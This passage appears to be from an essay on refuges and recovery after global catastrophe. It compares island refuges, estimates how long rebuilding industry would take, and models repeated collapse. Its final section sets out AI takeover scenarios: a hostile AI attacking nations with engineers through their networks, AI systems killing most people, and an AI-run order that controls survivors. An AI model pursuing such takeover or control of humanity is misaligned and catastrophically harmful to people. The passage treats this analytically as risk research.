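The best evidence that isolation protects people comes from the 1918 influenza pandemic. According to Turchin and Green, effective quarantine prevented any deaths from it in New Caledonia and American Samoa. American Samoa's governor knew about the disease from radio reports, so the island's quarantine depended partly on communication with the outside world. Uncontacted peoples would get no such warning, so they would have to turn everyone away all the time, as the Sentinelese do.

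Turchin and Green look for islands that are remote, fertile, geologically stable and easy to defend, with a good harbour and a mountain at least a kilometre high in case of tsunamis. They favour a permanent population of 100 to 1,000. Kerguelen, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean, is one of the most attractive of the 15 islands they compare. It has no airport, lies about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and has 3,000 sheep and a scientific station with about 45 people.

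A refuge that helps people survive may still make it hard for them to recover. Kerguelen, for example, has no large trees for building new ships, so once the last ship had rusted away, the survivors' descendants might never be able to leave. Turchin and Green suggest planting trees there in advance.

The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson gave more weight to recovery when they ranked 20 island states as refuges from an extreme pandemic. They considered only states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They scored each state on nine measures of population, location, resources and society. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland, with the others well behind. In a later study of nuclear winter and similar disasters, they added Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to their list of places most likely to keep producing enough food.

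Turchin and Green also suggest that New Zealand could maintain about a mid-twentieth-century level of technology on its own, and that its people might repopulate the world within several centuries.

Australia, New Zealand and Iceland would be promising places to rebuild because they have universities, engineers and farmland and are surrounded by ocean. But a hostile AI could target them early because of their universities and engineers. Nearly everyone in these countries uses the internet, and their computer networks would give the AI a way in.

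### From foraging back to industry

One of Rodriguez's readers complains that writers on catastrophe are vague about what recovery means. It could mean a population of billions, an industrial economy or a society that is advancing again, and a group might achieve one without the others.

Hanson argues that 100 people could not run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break, and most of their books would have little practical use. They would have to hunt and gather until there were enough of them to farm, then farm until they were numerous and close enough together to specialise. Hanson therefore suggests filling a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Beckstead replies that after most catastrophes many such people would still be alive outside it.

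Hanson expects that once the survivors' descendants could grow as fast as early farming societies, they would reach today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Those societies doubled in size about every thousand years, so 20 doublings would turn 100 people into about 100 million, and industry could speed up the remaining growth. But having to domesticate wild plants and animals slowed early farmers. Survivors who found maize and goats still alive could skip much of that work.

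Jehn (2024) estimates that going from foraging to a modern economy would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The first of three stages, from foraging to established farming, would take about 2,000 years, judging by the early Near East. Developing a complex pre-industrial society would take about 2,500 more, based on the typical pace in 23 regional histories, and industrialisation another 500. No single society has gone through all three stages at these speeds, and the estimate assumes a stable, warm climate.

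Most offline people would start much further along than uncontacted peoples. A farming village in Malawi has seed, hoes, people who can read and perhaps someone who can mend a motorcycle, so it could skip at least the first of Jehn's stages. Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers, and that very likely more than 50 million of them could feed themselves without global supply chains. Most could not build a power station, but they could feed the people relearning how to build one.

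Jehn thinks survivors would probably get back to a pre-industrial society, since people in China, Europe and the Americas built such societies largely independently. Rebuilding industry is much less certain because it has arisen only once, in Britain. According to Beckstead, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that industry depended on particular cultural practices around science and might never have developed anywhere if it had not developed in Europe. On this view, even survivors who knew modern science might not rebuild an industrial society, and uncontacted peoples would be less likely to build one. But all industrial societies descend from foragers, and after 3,000 years an uncontacted group's descendants might no longer want to be left alone.

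In a separate draft on recovery, Rodriguez is more optimistic. Britain's example spread too fast for anyone else to industrialise independently, so a single case doesn't show that industrialisation was a fluke. Some historians think China came close in the eleventh century, when it had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines. Survivors would also have engines to take apart and books to explain them. Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take between 100 and 3,700 years, or between 1,000 and 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

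Rodriguez then puts the odds of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. To get this range, Rodriguez multiplies the time needed by the annual risk that a natural event wipes out humanity, set at 1 in 870,000 because the human genus has survived about that long. The calculation assumes that survivors will eventually industrialise if nothing kills them first. Rodriguez has since become more worried that they might not, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

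Fuel is another point of disagreement. Hanson doubts that the loss of natural resources would matter much, because past growth rates don't seem to have depended on them. Jehn notes that earlier generations have already used much of the easily reached coal and metal. A Happier World, a video series based on a book by the philosopher Will MacAskill, warns that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise without accessible coal. They could reuse steel and copper from ruined cities, but not coal that has already been burned.

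In a comment on that video, Haydn Belfield summarises his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*, a book about past and possible future collapses. He considers a collapse without recovery unlikely but not impossible. He thinks the ethical and political systems that would dominate the recovered world matter more, since they could be much worse than today's. For example, a society founded by a warlord might regain electricity and hospitals but still have no elections generations later.

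### What if civilisation collapses again?

Turchin and Green describe how one collapse could lead to others. Looting a ruined city is easier than learning to make things, so gangs might live off the remains until nobody remembered how anything worked. They could then build cruel empires that fought one another and collapsed. Each recovery would have fewer resources than the last, and humanity might eventually die out. Large islands beyond the gangs' reach could prevent this if they kept their schools open.

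Suppose that after a collapse, survivors have a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding an industrial civilisation, and that any civilisation they rebuild has a 50 per cent chance of becoming permanently secure and otherwise collapses again. The first attempt then has a 45 per cent chance of succeeding (0.9 × 0.5). If the odds stay the same for every later attempt, the chance that at least one attempt eventually succeeds is 82 per cent. If the chance of rebuilding halves after each new collapse because the best ores and fuels are gone, it falls to 56 per cent.

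These numbers are made up, but they show why a high chance of recovering once doesn't guarantee a long future. A rebuilt civilisation would eventually be able to build dangerous technology again, including AI.

### When the cause is still active

After an AI catastrophe, the systems that caused it might still be running, whereas an asteroid strikes once and survivors can start to rebuild when the effects subside. Survivors' options would depend on whether the AI systems had been defeated by people, had broken down, or were still in control.

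If people had defeated an attempted takeover, the aftermath would probably resemble the social collapse Beckstead describes. Billions of people, including engineers and doctors, might still be alive, but they might have wrecked power grids and networks to win. Offline farmers could feed themselves and some of their neighbours during the repairs. People would have to decide which computers to trust, since a copy of the AI might remain on any of them. They would also still know how to build another AI. They might ban advanced chips, but a country that secretly kept some would have a large advantage over countries that didn't.

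AI systems might instead kill most people and then fail because nobody was left to maintain them. Their chips would wear out within about a decade, so groups that stayed hidden for that long could come out and find the cities empty. Uncontacted peoples could matter most in this case, because they might be the only large groups left. Other survivors would need to rebuild quickly. Rodriguez notes that petrol goes off after about five years and diesel after ten, and thinks recovery would become much harder once everyone who had seen modern systems working had died. An old AI could be dangerous if somebody restored power to a data centre too soon, although that danger would fade as the machines and their stored data decayed.

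Under a working AI-run order, survivors could raise children and grow crops, but they would need its permission to recover further because they could not hide mines and furnaces from satellites. Even an underground refuge of the kind Baum and colleagues describe would have to release waste heat, which could reveal its location. Beckstead leaves totalitarian regimes out of the analysis because refuges would do little to reduce the harm such regimes cause.

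Rodriguez's high odds of recovery would not apply here either, since they allow only for natural dangers. Suppose the order had a 1 per cent chance each century of destroying the survivors' society, perhaps to take their land. The society would have a 69 per cent chance of lasting 3,700 years, the upper end of Rodriguez's best guess for recovery, but a less than 4 per cent chance of lasting 33,000 years, the pessimistic limit. The order could also fail. If it had the same 1 per cent chance of breaking down each century, the survivors would be about as likely to outlast it as to be destroyed by it. But if AI systems could preserve their goals and repair themselves for millions of years, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think possible, waiting for the order to fail would be a poor strategy.
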